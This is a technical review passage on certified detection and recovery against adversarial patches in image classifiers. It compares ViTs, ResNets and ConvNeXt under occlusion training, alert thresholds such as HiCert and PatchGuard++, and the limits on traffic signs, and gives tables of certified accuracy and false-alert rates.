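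After Greedy Cutout, with 36 masks on ImageNet, ConvNeXt had slightly higher certified recovery than the ViT against a 1% patch (66.5% to 65.6%) but lower against a 3% patch (59.4% to 62.3%). It outperformed the ResNet by 2.6 to 2.9 points against 1%, 2% and 3% patches. At 3%, switching from the ResNet to ConvNeXt, which is also a convolutional network, therefore closed half of the gap between the ResNet and the ViT.

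ConvNeXt's lead at the 1% patch size disappeared in two other set-ups. With nine larger masks instead of 36, the ViT was ahead at every patch size, by 59.5% to 59.1% at 1% and by 57.7% to 53.6% at 3%. Training with random Cutout instead of Greedy Cutout also put the ViT ahead at every size on ImageNet. ConvNeXt's lead was less than a point in one of several set-ups, so it could easily be due to chance in training.

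The ranking also depends on the dataset. On the ten-class ImageNette, ConvNeXt and the ViT were within 0.2 points of each other after Greedy Cutout with 36 masks. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, certified accuracy was 92.0% for the ViT, 87.3% for ConvNeXt and 84.3% for the ResNet, so ConvNeXt was closer to the ResNet than to the ViT.

In the PatchCensor results on CIFAR-10, the CNN overtook the ViT as the patch grew, whereas in these ImageNet results the CNN was ahead only with the smallest patch. If convolution consistently helped or hurt with large missing regions, the CNN's performance relative to the ViT should have shifted in the same direction in both experiments. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation for both results.

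Pretraining also confounds this comparison. ConvNeXt was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset with about 22,000 classes, then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000. Its advantage over the ResNet could come from the extra images, its newer design, or both.

### Tests since 2025

Newer networks haven't settled the question, because few researchers have compared them on certified accuracy. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues tested CertMask with a ResNetV2-50, a ViT-B/16 and a ResMLP, the same three networks that PatchCleanser used in 2021. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested their recovery method only with ViTs and left other networks to future work. They built it on PatchCURE's code, which comes with a customised ViT and with BagNet, a CNN. They report that the original BagNet version couldn't certify any images against two patches, whatever the patch size. But BagNet is a poor stand-in for modern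 CNNs, because each of its features depends on only a small part of the image.

The most relevant recent test of occlusion in general used CLIP models, which learn by matching images with captions. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports that transformers did substantially better than the alternatives when the occlusion was scattered across the image. The paper attributes this to attention, which relates distant parts of the image from the start.

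But two of the models in that study, PE-Core and CLIPA, have the same architecture and input size, and PE-Core tolerated occlusion better. The paper attributes this mainly to stronger augmentation, such as cropping and colour changes, and a better dataset. So pretraining can make a visible difference even with the same architecture. The paper also recommends training on realistic occlusion patterns and masked images, which would make little sense if choosing a transformer were enough.

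This is only indirect evidence for patch detection, not least because scattered occlusion tends to exaggerate the advantage of transformers.

Pretraining may have the same effect in certified detection. Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that ViP had a gap of 9.1 points between clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch. PatchCensor's fine-tuned ViT had a gap of 13.3 points under the same certification condition. ViP's pretraining on hidden tokens may explain the smaller gap, but the measurements come from different set-ups, and the difference in masks could also contribute.

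### An experiment that would isolate architecture

A controlled test would train all the networks from scratch on the same images with the same augmentations, excluding any that erase or paste over regions. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small ViT would be good candidates because they are similar in size, with 22 to 29 million parameters. Their clean accuracy should also be close, since a network can't certify an image it misclassifies.

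Each network would then need three kinds of further training: on whole images, on images with randomly placed squares masked out, and on images with the single mask that gives the highest loss. The number of passes through the data should be the same, but the researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each network, with the same number of attempts, to avoid handicapping one of them as the PatchCensor comparison may have done.

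A comparison of the architectures would also need to vary how the masked region is removed. One version would use the same grey square for every network. The other would use the best method available for each, which means dropping tokens for the ViT and applying Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking to the two CNNs. If the ViT drops tokens but the CNNs don't use layer masking, only the ViT can ignore missing regions cleanly.

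The researchers would test all the networks with the same covering mask set and report certified accuracy for detection and clean accuracy for several training runs of each network. Both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 would be worth including because the effect of fine-tuning differed so much between them.

If the ViT beat the CNNs on images masked with grey squares after all three kinds of training, its advantage would come from the architecture. If it beat them only when it could drop tokens, the advantage would come from the method of removal, and layer masking should help the CNNs catch up. If its lead disappeared after training on the worst mask, the main benefit of a ViT would be that it needs less training.

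Zhou and colleagues (2025) have made part of this comparison by running certified detection with a ResNet-50, an ordinary ViT and a ViT pretrained on hidden tokens. All three used the same pixel masks, but their pretraining differed. An easier first step would be to take two networks trained the same way, such as the ResNet-50 and small ViT from Jain and colleagues, and count how many images each classifies correctly under every one of PatchCensor's 144 masks.

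## What occlusion training does to clean accuracy and false alerts

Almost every image that a deployed detector receives will have no patch on it, so its users will mostly notice its false alerts and its mistakes on ordinary pictures. Training for agreement usually reduces false alerts and raises certified accuracy by about the same amount, while lowering clean accuracy only slightly. It can fail, though, when the masked copies of an image come to agree on a wrong label. Another approach keeps the classifier and changes the rule for raising an alert, but this mostly reduces false alerts by certifying fewer images, or the reverse.

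### Three outcomes for a clean image

Under plain agreement, the detector certifies exactly the images it classifies correctly without an alert. This holds for any classifier, set of masks or training method.

The remaining images either raise an alert or get a wrong label that all the copies share. Write C for the share of clean images whose copies agree on the true label, W for the share whose copies agree on a wrong one, and F for the share that raises a false alert. Then

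C + W + F = 100%.

When training turns disagreement into agreement, F falls and the images move to C or W. An image that moves to C gains a certificate and a correct answer. An image that moves to W also lowers the false alert rate, but the user gets a wrong answer with no warning. A lower false alert rate is therefore an improvement only if the images that left F haven't moved to W.

Huang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.8% for PatchCensor on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of about 67%. Their clean accuracy does not count false alerts as errors. If it did, it would also be about 67%.

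### False alerts before and after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues also report how often all the copies agree, which is C + W, so F and W follow by subtraction. The table shows the results for the ViT and ResNet-50 they compared, with a 2% patch, before and after masked fine-tuning. All figures are percentages of clean test images, and the images not counted in the first two columns are certified.

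| Dataset and network | False alert | Agreement on a wrong label | Accuracy on whole images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 26.5 → 24.1 | 6.3 → 6.5 | 81.8 → 82.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 39.8 → 37.0 | 4.2 → 6.7 | 80.6 → 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 9.7 → 6.9 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 98.7 → 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 31.2 → 13.0 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 96.8 → 97.7 |
| Food-101, ViT | 25.1 → 29.1 | 2.6 → 3.3 | 86.5 → 83.4 |
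| Food-101, ResNet | 38.2 → 33.1 | 1.5 → 2.1 | 84.5 → 84.7 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 58.7 → 28.8 | 0.4 → 0.9 | 97.4 → 97.1 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 77.9 → 50.6 | 0.0 → 1.1 | 92.5 → 92.5 |

Fine-tuning reduced false alerts in seven of the eight cases. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, nearly every image that stopped raising an alert gained a certificate. The clearest example is the ResNet on CIFAR-10, where false alerts fell by 18.2 points and certified accuracy rose by 18.3 points.

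The ResNet on ImageNet improved less than the ViT, although their false alert rates fell by about the same amount. The ResNet's rate fell by 2.8 points, but its share of certified images rose by only 0.3 points. The share of images whose copies all agree on a wrong label rose by the other 2.5 points. Among the answers that this detector gave without an alert, the share of wrong ones rose from 7.0% to 10.7%.

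The ViT on Food-101 got worse on every measure. It lost three points of accuracy on whole images, which explains only part of the decline, because the share of its correctly classified images that passed under every mask also fell, from 83.6% to 81.1%. With the largest patch, which covers a quarter of the image, however, the same kind of fine-tuning reduced its false alerts from 62.9% to 57.2%.

Some of these alerts are useful. After fine-tuning, the ViT on ImageNet flagged 24.1% of clean images. It had labelled just over half of these correctly (13.3% of all clean images), so those alerts were unnecessary, but it had mislabelled the other 10.8%, and the alerts kept those wrong labels from reaching the user. The detector therefore reduced the share of clean images for which the user would receive a wrong label from 17.3% to 6.5%.

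Even so, a false alert rate of 24% is very high for a system whose alerts people have to check. If one image in 10,000 carried a patch, the detector would raise about 2,400 false alerts for every attack. Defending against larger patches raises the rate further. For a patch covering a quarter of the image, the ViT flagged 60.9% of clean ImageNet images before fine-tuning and 51.8% after, and the ResNet flagged 74.6% and 62.7%. Fine-tuning reduces false alerts most at this patch size in absolute terms, especially for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the rate fell from 81.4% to 34.2%, but on ImageNet both models still flag more than half of clean images.

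### What training costs on whole images

Training on random occlusions barely reduced clean accuracy in the PatchCleanser experiments and in those of McCoyd and colleagues. Training on the most damaging masks reduces it slightly more, at least on ImageNet.

Saha and colleagues measured clean accuracy for double masking, which always returns a label and so never raises an alert. On ImageNet, with masks for a 3% patch, a ViT scored 83.1% after training with random Cutout and 82.0% after training with Greedy Cutout. ConvNeXt also lost about a point, and the ResNet lost 0.3. The baselines already include random Cutout, so these drops come from choosing the worst masks and add to any loss from occlusion training in general.

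Whether losing about a point of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on the patch size. Against a 3% patch, the ViT lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 4.2 points of certified recovery. Against a 2% patch it lost 1.2 and gained 1.9, and against a 1% patch it lost 1.4 and gained only 0.4. The ResNet's trade-off was much better with the smallest patch, where it lost 0.3 points and gained 4.7.

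Occlusion training often doesn't reduce clean accuracy on datasets with small images. With Greedy Cutout, the ViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 98.6% to 98.8%, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the accuracy of both the ResNet and the ViT changed by at most 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.7%. These small gains and losses don't mean much without repeated training runs.

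The fine-tuning settings, rather than the missing regions, may have caused the ResNet's five-point loss in the PatchCensor comparison. If the missing regions had caused it, larger regions should have led to a larger loss. But Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate ResNet for each of seven patch sizes, and all seven had between 75.5% and 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet, whether training hid 2% of the image or a third. On Food-101, the ViT even kept more of its accuracy with the largest missing regions (85.6%) than with the smallest (83.3%). Fine-tuning the same ResNet on whole ImageNet images with the same settings would test this explanation, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a run.

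On CIFAR-10, large missing regions themselves seem to reduce clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the ResNet with the smallest regions raised its accuracy by 0.8 points, while fine-tuning with the largest lowered it by 1.2.

A loss of clean accuracy matters less in a detector than elsewhere. An image whose occluded copies disagree raises an alert whether or not the classifier labels the whole image correctly, so the user sees no change if the classifier starts to mislabel it. The harm comes when an image loses its certificate or when all its copies agree on the wrong label. For the ResNet on ImageNet, about half of the additional mistakes raised an alert and the rest did not.

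### Ignoring copies the classifier is unsure about

Many false alerts come from a few masked copies on which the classifier gives two labels similar scores. A detector could ignore these copies, as the first certified detectors did, but then clean and certified accuracy are no longer linked.

McCoyd and colleagues use masks two pixels wider than the patch and move them one pixel at a time, so that nine neighbouring masks, arranged in a 3 × 3 block, all hide any given patch. They go through every such block of predictions as follows:

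1. For each class, take the nine confidence scores, discard the lowest and average the other eight.
2. If the average for some class reaches a threshold τ, the block votes for that class. Otherwise it abstains.
3. If the votes include two different classes, raise an alert. If not, return the class that received votes.

They certify an image only if every block votes for the true label. An abstention doesn't raise an alert, but it rules out a certificate, because an attacker could put the patch where that block's masks hide it. The block would still abstain, and the attacker could influence all the others.

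One handwritten digit illustrates the problem. The model classifies it correctly except under a cluster of neighbouring masks, where it predicts a different digit. If each block only needs a unanimous label, the detector raises a false alert. With τ = 0.9, the model isn't confident enough for the wrong digit to get any votes, so there is no alert. But a sticker could go undetected in the blocks that now abstain.

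A higher threshold means fewer alerts and fewer certificates. McCoyd and colleagues report three settings for CIFAR-10 with a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, counting alerts as errors:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct without an alert, but not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 78.8% | 77.6% | 1.2% |
| Intermediate | 90.6% | 62.1% | 28.5% |
| Least sensitive | 92.4% | 43.8% | 48.6% |

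The last column would be zero under plain agreement. The tradeoff also worsens as sensitivity falls. Going from the most sensitive setting to the intermediate one lowers certified accuracy by 15.5 points and raises clean accuracy by 11.8. The next step lowers certified accuracy by another 18.3 points but raises clean accuracy by only 1.8, since the network labels just 92.5% of whole images correctly to begin with.

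Discarding the lowest score is a better tradeoff than raising the threshold. Because the other eight of the nine copies in each block can still decide the vote, the detector can certify an image despite an isolated error, which plain agreement doesn't allow. However, discarding a score requires larger masks. On small images they need only two extra pixels, but on large ones, moving the mask one pixel at a time would take far too long. For these, McCoyd and colleagues propose masks three steps wider than the patch. With a 32-pixel patch and 16-pixel steps, such a mask is 80 pixels wide and covers almost three times the area of the 47-pixel mask that would be enough to hide the patch once.

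*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) uses a simpler threshold. Its detector raises an alert only if some masked prediction differs from the label predicted without a mask and has confidence above τ. An image is certified only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above τ. The detector uses BagNet, a CNN in which each feature depends on only 33 × 33 pixels. A patch can affect only a limited number of features, so the detector masks features instead of pixels and runs the part of the network that needs the most computation just once per image.

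On ImageNet with a 2% patch, lowering the confidence threshold τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0% and reduced clean accuracy, with alerts counted as errors, from 62.9% to 60.9%. At 0.3, certified accuracy was 45.4% and clean accuracy was 56.1%. Xiang and Mittal consider it a strength of the design that certified accuracy rises much faster than clean accuracy falls. This holds at high thresholds, where few copies are confident enough to count, but the advantage shrinks as τ falls. Between 0.5 and 0.3, certified accuracy rose 6.4 points while clean accuracy fell 4.8. At a threshold of zero, no copy abstains, and the rule only checks whether the copies agree.

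### HiCert certifies more images by raising more alerts

HiCert, the detector Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead treats low confidence as a reason for an alert. It raises an alert if any masked copy has a different label from the unmasked image, or if the confidence on any masked copy is below τ. This lets it certify an image even when some masked copies have the wrong label, as long as the confidence on each of those copies is below τ.

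The proof again uses the copy in which a mask hides the whole patch. The attacker can't change this copy's label or confidence. If the label is correct, HiCert raises an alert on any wrong answer, just as plain agreement does. If the label is wrong, the certificate guarantees that the copy's confidence is below τ, which also triggers an alert.

In the earlier example, a classifier reads a 50 km/h sign as 100 km/h under some masks, which lets an attacker get past plain agreement. If the classifier is only 60% confident in the 100 under the mask that hides the patch, HiCert with τ = 0.8 still raises an alert, because the attacker can't alter that copy to raise the classifier's confidence. If the classifier were 90% confident, the attack could succeed, and HiCert wouldn't certify the sign.

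Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet with a 2% patch, 36 masks and a ViT pretrained as a masked autoencoder. With τ = 0.8, HiCert certified 82.0% of images, nearly all of the 82.5% that the classifier got right and that could therefore be certified. Plain agreement certified 69.3% with the same network. The advantage was about as large on CIFAR-100 (88.4% against 75.0%) and larger on GTSRB (91.7% against 74.3%).

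But HiCert raised a false alert on 48.6% of the images that the classifier labels correctly, compared with 16.0% for plain agreement. Zhou and colleagues also ran the PatchGuard++ rule on the same network, and their detailed results show what each rule does with 100 ordinary photographs:

| Rule | Right, no alert | Wrong, no alert | Alert | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 17.2 | 0.8 | 42.4 |
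| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 14.1 | 8.0 | 61.4 |
| Plain agreement | 69.3 | 6.6 | 24.1 | 69.3 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 61.4 | 3.7 | 34.9 | 77.9 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 42.4 | 1.1 | 56.5 | 82.0 |

(The last column counts only certified images that the classifier labels correctly.)

With τ = 0.8, PatchGuard++ answers 82.0% of images correctly without an alert and certifies 42.4%, while HiCert answers 42.4% correctly without an alert and certifies 82.0%. The figures swap because, at the same threshold, each rule certifies a correctly classified image under the condition in which the other raises no alert. PatchGuard++ raises no alert and HiCert certifies the image exactly when no masked copy gets a wrong label with high confidence. HiCert raises no alert and PatchGuard++ certifies the image exactly when every masked copy gets the right label with high confidence.

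Zhou and colleagues don't list HiCert's false alerts on the other two datasets, but the swap also lets us calculate them. At τ = 0.8, HiCert must flag about 42% of the correctly classified images on CIFAR-100 and 45% on GTSRB, compared with 17% and 24% for plain agreement.

Nearly half of HiCert's certificates at τ = 0.8 belong to images that raise an alert even without a patch. Under plain agreement, such an image may stop raising an alert once an attacker adds a patch, and HiCert rules that out. But the user doesn't get a usable answer for the image in either case. McCoyd and colleagues count an image as certified only if it also raises no alert. By that standard, HiCert would score 42.4% and plain agreement 69.3%.

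With τ = 1, HiCert flags and certifies every image, so certified accuracy that includes flagged images means little without the false alert rate. In a smaller test with a total patch area of 1%, HiCert's certified accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.0% when the attacker could use one square to 81.1% for a rectangle of any shape and 80.2% for two squares. False alerts on correctly classified images rose from 47.1% to 55.6% and 61.2%, respectively.

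Zhou and colleagues defend the trade-off for systems where safety comes first. In their example, a checkpoint gives less scrutiny to people or items that the classifier recognises without an alert, so those answers have to be reliable. At τ = 0.8, 97.5% of HiCert's unflagged answers on clean images were right, compared with 91.3% for plain agreement and 82.7% for the PatchGuard++ rule. HiCert also certifies about two thirds of the images that the classifier gets wrong, meaning that it flags them both unpatched and with any allowed patch.

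They supported this with real attacks on 500 images from each dataset. The attack followed the classifier's gradients from 80 random starting points per image, with 150 steps each, and an image counted as defended only if no harmful version went undetected at any step. In one ImageNet comparison, HiCert with τ = 0.8 defended 94% of the images and plain agreement defended 67.2%. The attack did not use the alert rule, so an attacker who targeted the threshold might do better on images without a certificate.

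For users who find the false alerts too frequent, Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures of the same item before deciding. But if the system accepts an item as soon as one picture raises no alert, an attacker gets several chances to find a view that HiCert can't certify.

CrossCert, an earlier detector from the same group, reduces alerts in a different way. It runs two certified recovery methods and compares their labels. For some images, it guarantees that an attacked version still gets the correct label without an alert, a guarantee that neither plain agreement nor HiCert provides. It is slower because it has to run both methods. CrossCert certified 64.8% of ImageNet images for detection against a 2% patch and 73.2% of CIFAR-100 images against a 2.4% patch, so its certified accuracy does not exceed that of plain agreement.

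### Thresholds don't replace training

Neither PatchGuard++ nor HiCert can increase the share of images that a detector both answers correctly and certifies. Under both rules, that share consists of the images whose masked copies all have the right label and enough confidence, while plain agreement requires only the right label. On ImageNet, the share fell from 69.3% to 61.4% with τ = 0.5 and to 42.4% with τ = 0.8. With a given set of masks, only a classifier that labels more of the masked copies correctly can raise it.

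Such a classifier also helps the threshold rules. With τ = 0.8, the highest loss over all the masks decides what happens to a correctly classified image:

- Below 0.22, the true label has a probability of more than 80% under every mask. HiCert answers the image without an alert, and PatchGuard++ certifies it.
- Below 0.69, every copy has the right label, so plain agreement both answers and certifies the image.
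- Below 1.61, the true label keeps a probability of more than 20%, so no wrong label can reach 80%. HiCert certifies the image, and PatchGuard++ answers it without an alert.

Training on the worst mask lowers this highest loss, which can move an image past any of the three limits. Changing the rule changes only which limit applies to the alert and which to the certificate.

The measurements fit this. Zhou and colleagues also ran HiCert on ImageNet with an ordinary ViT and a ResNet-50. Their text assigns the threshold rules' results to the wrong networks. As printed, the ResNet would certify more images under PatchGuard++ than under plain agreement, which is impossible. With τ = 0.8, the ViT certified 73.6% of images and the ResNet 70.1%. With the networks swapped back, the ViT answered 57.8% correctly without an alert and the ResNet 45.5%, so the ViT did better on both measures. The ViT pretrained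 on hidden tokens did better still at τ = 0.5, certifying 77.9% and answering 61.4% correctly without an alert.

Replacing PatchGuard++'s BagNet with the pretrained ViT at τ = 0.5 also raised certified accuracy from 39.0% to 61.4% and clean accuracy from 60.9% to 77.9%, though the masks changed too. No threshold for BagNet improved both clean and certified accuracy.

These comparisons involve different networks with different pretraining, so they show the value of a more tolerant classifier in general. Nobody seems to have published results for a threshold rule on one network before and after occlusion training. McCoyd and colleagues come closest. Their detector failed without occlusion training even though it had a threshold, so the threshold was no substitute for the training in that test.

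Occlusion training could work against HiCert, which depends on the classifier having low confidence when it is wrong. Fine-tuning on masked images trains a network to classify confidently even when part of the image is hidden. In the PatchCensor comparison, the ResNet's predictions on masked images agreed on a wrong label more often after fine-tuning. If its confidence in those labels also rose, HiCert would lose some of the low-confidence mistakes it relies on.

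A developer who retrains the classifier should choose the threshold again, because the same value can give very different results with different networks. At τ = 0.8, HiCert classified 57.8% of ImageNet images correctly without an alert when it used the ordinary ViT, but only 42.4% when it used the ViT pretrained on hidden tokens, even though the pretrained ViT does better under plain agreement. For the ViT pretrained on hidden tokens, Zhou and colleagues found that thresholds up to 0.4 changed little and that false alerts rose sharply above 0.8.

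## When the occlusion hides the part that decides the class

Occlusion training teaches a classifier to use whatever a mask leaves visible. In most photographs that is enough to identify the class. A dog with its head covered, for example, still has visible legs and fur. But 30 km/h and 80 km/h signs have the same shape, red border and final zero, so if a mask covers the first digit, nothing else on the sign distinguishes them. Training cannot recover the hidden digit, and in some cases no detector could certify one sign and still classify the other correctly without raising an alert.

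### Two signs that differ only under the patch

Take a photograph x of a 30 sign, and a photograph z of an 80 sign that matches it pixel for pixel outside a region no larger than the patch. An attacker who starts from x can fill that region with the pixels from z:

x′ = (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ z = z

Here r has ones inside the region and zeros elsewhere. The patched 30 sign is the same image as the genuine 80 sign, so the detector has to give the same response to both. If the detector certifies x, it must output 30 or raise an alert on every patched version of x, including z. So it can't classify the genuine 80 sign as 80 without raising an alert.

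This argument holds for any masks, architecture or training method. Under plain agreement, the detector classifies a certified image correctly and raises no alert, so it can certify at most one of the two signs. If signs for 30, 50 and 80 all match outside the region, it can certify at most one of the three.

HiCert also raises an alert when the classifier's confidence on a masked copy is below a threshold. It can certify both signs, but only by raising an alert on both, even when nobody has altered them, because the two signs give the same masked copy when the digit is covered.

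Certified recovery fails in some cases where certified detection can succeed. Suppose the two signs differ only in two places, each small enough for a patch to cover. An attacker can change the first place on one sign or the second place on the other and get the same hybrid image. A recovery method would have to return two different labels for that image, so it can't certify both signs. A detector can certify both because it can raise an alert on the hybrid.

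Real photographs never match pixel for pixel, so this doesn't limit benchmark scores. A detector could certify a 30 sign and an 80 sign from different streets by using the differences in background. But the consequence still holds for each certified photograph. If someone changed only the digit on that 30 sign, and the change fit inside the patch, the detector would have to keep answering 30 or raise an alert.

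### Masks hide more than a patch can change

Many failures on signs come from the masks rather than the problem itself. Saxena and colleagues use 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels against a 5 × 5 pixel patch on a 32 × 32 image, so each mask covers more than three times the patch's area.

Turning a 3 into an 8 requires closing the two gaps on its left side. GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark, crops each photograph to the sign plus a 10% margin, according to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023). The sign is then about 26 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image, and its digits are probably taller than five pixels. If so, a 5 × 5 patch couldn't redraw the whole digit, but a 9 × 9 mask could hide most of it.

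For a mask-based detector, though, the size of the mask sets the limit. If two signs look the same once a mask covers the digit, the classifier gives both masked copies the same label. That label is wrong for one of them, and training can only change which one.

Smaller masks help, but they require more masked copies of each image. On a 32-pixel image, moving the mask three pixels at a time instead of five allows a 7 × 7 mask but increases the number of copies from 36 to 100. Moving it one pixel at a time allows a mask no larger than the patch but requires 784 copies. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that adding masks raised certified recovery a lot at first, then by less and less. Saxena and colleagues used 36 masks throughout, so it is unclear how many of their failures smaller masks would fix.

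Attacks on real images also suggest that certificates understate how well detectors do on signs. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that plain agreement failed to certify about 26% of GTSRB images against a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image. But their attack got past the detector on only 6.8% to 18.8% of the images they attacked, even with patches up to 96 pixels wide. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

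### Training with the centre of the sign covered

Saxena and colleagues measured certified recovery for a small CNN and a pretrained ResNet-50 on GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic sign. The patch covered 2.4% of the image.

After normal training, the small CNN misclassified 50% to 59% of the signs under the four central masks, compared with about 3% under masks at the border. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test sample qualified for a certificate. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to the masks hiding the digits.

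Their remedy, mask-aware training, blanks out the areas under two of the defence's own masks in every training image. The program draws one mask uniformly from all 36. It draws the other from the 16 masks in the middle of the grid half the time, and from all 36 otherwise. The defence doesn't change, so the proof still applies.

The table shows their results in per cent, with clean accuracy measured for the whole double-masking procedure.

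| Network and training | Certified recovery | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, normal | 1.7 | 93.8 | 72.8 |
| Small CNN, mask-aware | 53.5 | 93.2 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 4.8 | 96.1 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 60.0 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The last column comes from an attack that optimised a patch for each image at a random position. It targeted the classifier without the defence, so a better attack could lower these figures, though never below certified recovery. With normal training, double masking did slightly worse under this attack than no defence (72.8% against 76.1% for the small CNN), because the classifier misclassified so many masked copies.

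Hidden digits explain only part of the initial failure. Speed limit signs make up about a third of the 2,000 test images, so misreading all of them under the central masks would give the small CNN an error of only 33%, but its error was 50% to 59%. The CNN also certified just 34 of the 1,349 other signs. Many of the signs in this larger group have a distinctive shape or a larger symbol, so a network could learn to recognise them with the centre covered.

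The improvement may therefore come entirely from signs that don't show a speed limit. The ResNet's 60.0% is 1,200 images, and 1,349 images show those other signs. Saxena and colleagues give no results by class after training, so the total doesn't show whether any speed-limit sign became certifiable.

They report that the cluster of errors under the central masks disappeared. This suggests that the trained CNN classifies at least some speed-limit signs correctly under one central mask, perhaps because part of a digit is still visible. But recovery involves pairs of masks, which can hide much more of the number.

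The emphasis on the centre is mild. At least one of the four central masks appears in about 27% of the training images, compared with 21% if the program drew both masks uniformly. Saxena and colleagues don't report a run with uniform draws, so it's unclear whether the emphasis matters.

They also have no baseline with Cutout or Greedy Cutout. They use normal training to represent what they call the original PatchCleanser, but Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned their networks with Cutout by default. On house numbers, Cutout alone produced a similar jump, and Saha and colleagues found that random draws from the defence's masks did no better than free Cutout. The experiment shows that traffic signs need occlusion training, but without those baselines it can't show that they need this particular version.

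Each network was trained only once, so chance may explain part of the 6.5-point difference between the two trained networks, but not gains of more than 50 points.

### Detection on the same signs

Huang and colleagues measured certified detection on GTSRB with PatchCensor. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, without and with masked fine-tuning. Mask widths are for a 224-pixel image.

| Patch | Mask width | ViT | ResNet-50 |
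|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32 pixels | 70.3 → 83.1 | 36.1 → 56.8 |
| 2.0% | 48 pixels | 40.9 → 70.3 | 22.0 → 48.4 |
| 8.2% | 80 pixels | 18.4 → 49.3 | 7.2 → 27.8 |
| 25.0% | 128 pixels | 6.7 → 28.3 | 4.1 → 15.4 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary gives 83.7% for the fine-tuned ViT with a 2% patch, which is higher than the detailed figure for a patch a quarter of that size. Zhou and colleagues noticed the conflict and also used the detailed results.

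Without masked fine-tuning, the ViT lost 29 points on traffic signs when the mask was widened from 32 to 48 pixels, but only 5 points on ImageNet. A 48-pixel mask covers about a fifth of the image's width, which is apparently enough to hide the part that decides the class on many signs. Masked fine-tuning recovered most of the loss, so much of the evidence for the class must still have been visible.

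The ResNet's 48.4% understates what a convolutional network can do here. Saxena and colleagues' ResNet certified 60.0% for recovery, the harder guarantee, with a slightly larger patch and wider masks relative to the image. Even their small CNN, at 53.5%, exceeded the PatchCensor figure. The test samples differ, but fine-tuning more likely explains the gap, because Huang and colleagues' ResNet labelled only 92.5% of whole images correctly, compared with 97.9% for Saxena and colleagues'.

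Zhou and colleagues' tests show how little accuracy on whole signs reveals about occluded ones. They ran plain agreement with three networks against a 16-pixel patch (0.5% of the image):

| Network | Accuracy on whole signs | Certified, GTSRB | Certified, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT pretrained on hidden tokens | 97.5% | 82.2% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary ViT | 98.8% | 59.1% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.9% | 42.8% | 61.1% |

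All three networks classify whole signs almost equally well, but their certified accuracy on signs differs by up to 39 percentage points. The ordinary ViT and the ResNet certified a smaller share of traffic signs than of ImageNet photographs, even though they classify whole signs far more accurately than whole photographs. With a 32-pixel patch, the ViT pretrained on hidden tokens certified 74.3% of the signs under plain agreement, compared with 70.3% for PatchCensor's fine-tuned ViT.

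### Object size and class

Huang and colleagues think GTSRB is difficult because the sign fills most of the image, so a missing region nearly always falls on it. On the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, however, Xiang and colleagues found that certified recovery generally rose with object size, which they measured with the dataset's bounding boxes. A 32-pixel patch completely hides some of the smallest objects, so a defence can use only the background.

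PatchCensor shows the same pattern for detection. Among the 20% of ImageNet images with the smallest objects, it certified 51.0%, compared with 62% to 69% across all of ImageNet, depending on mask size and fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on CIFAR-10. They shrank each picture, padded it back to its original size and kept the assumed patch at 2.4% of the padded image:

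| Width of the picture within 32 pixels | Accuracy on whole images | Certified detection |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (original) | 98.8% | 88.9% |
| 28 | 98.3% | 84.5% |
| 24 | 97.8% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 66.6% |

At the smallest size, the network still recognised nearly all the images, but certified detection had fallen by 22 points. PatchCensor's mask for this patch covers about 8% of the original image and 21% of the smallest one. Shrinking also removes detail, but accuracy on whole images changed little, which suggests that certified detection fell mostly because the mask covered more of the image.

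These results fit the traffic sign results if the effect depends on the size of the deciding feature relative to the mask. A traffic sign is a large object whose class may depend on one small digit, while a hamster of the same size has many features that identify it.

Differences in certification rates between ImageNet classes support this. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of rapeseed and of the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, but only 4% of the images labelled "screen". Rapeseed often fills a photograph with yellow flowers, so a mask leaves plenty of them visible. Screens can be large too, but ImageNet has separate classes for monitors, televisions and desktop computers, and a mask may hide the details that distinguish them. Xiang and colleagues conclude that object size explains only part of the variation between classes.

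Huang and colleagues give an example of two kinds of turtle that non-experts find hard to tell apart. On a photograph of a mud turtle, 69 of PatchCensor's 122 predictions were "mud turtle" and 53 were "terrapin". An adversarial patch made all 122 "terrapin", so the detector raised no alert.

Zhou and colleagues looked at the images that HiCert couldn't certify even with a threshold of 0.9. Some contained two objects from different classes, so hiding one left the other visible. Others contained a single object whose apparent class changed when it was masked. More training on the same labels won't help much with the first group, because the classifier's answer reasonably describes what is still visible. Zhou and colleagues suggest certifying several labels per image for the first group, and using reliable information from around the masked region for the second.

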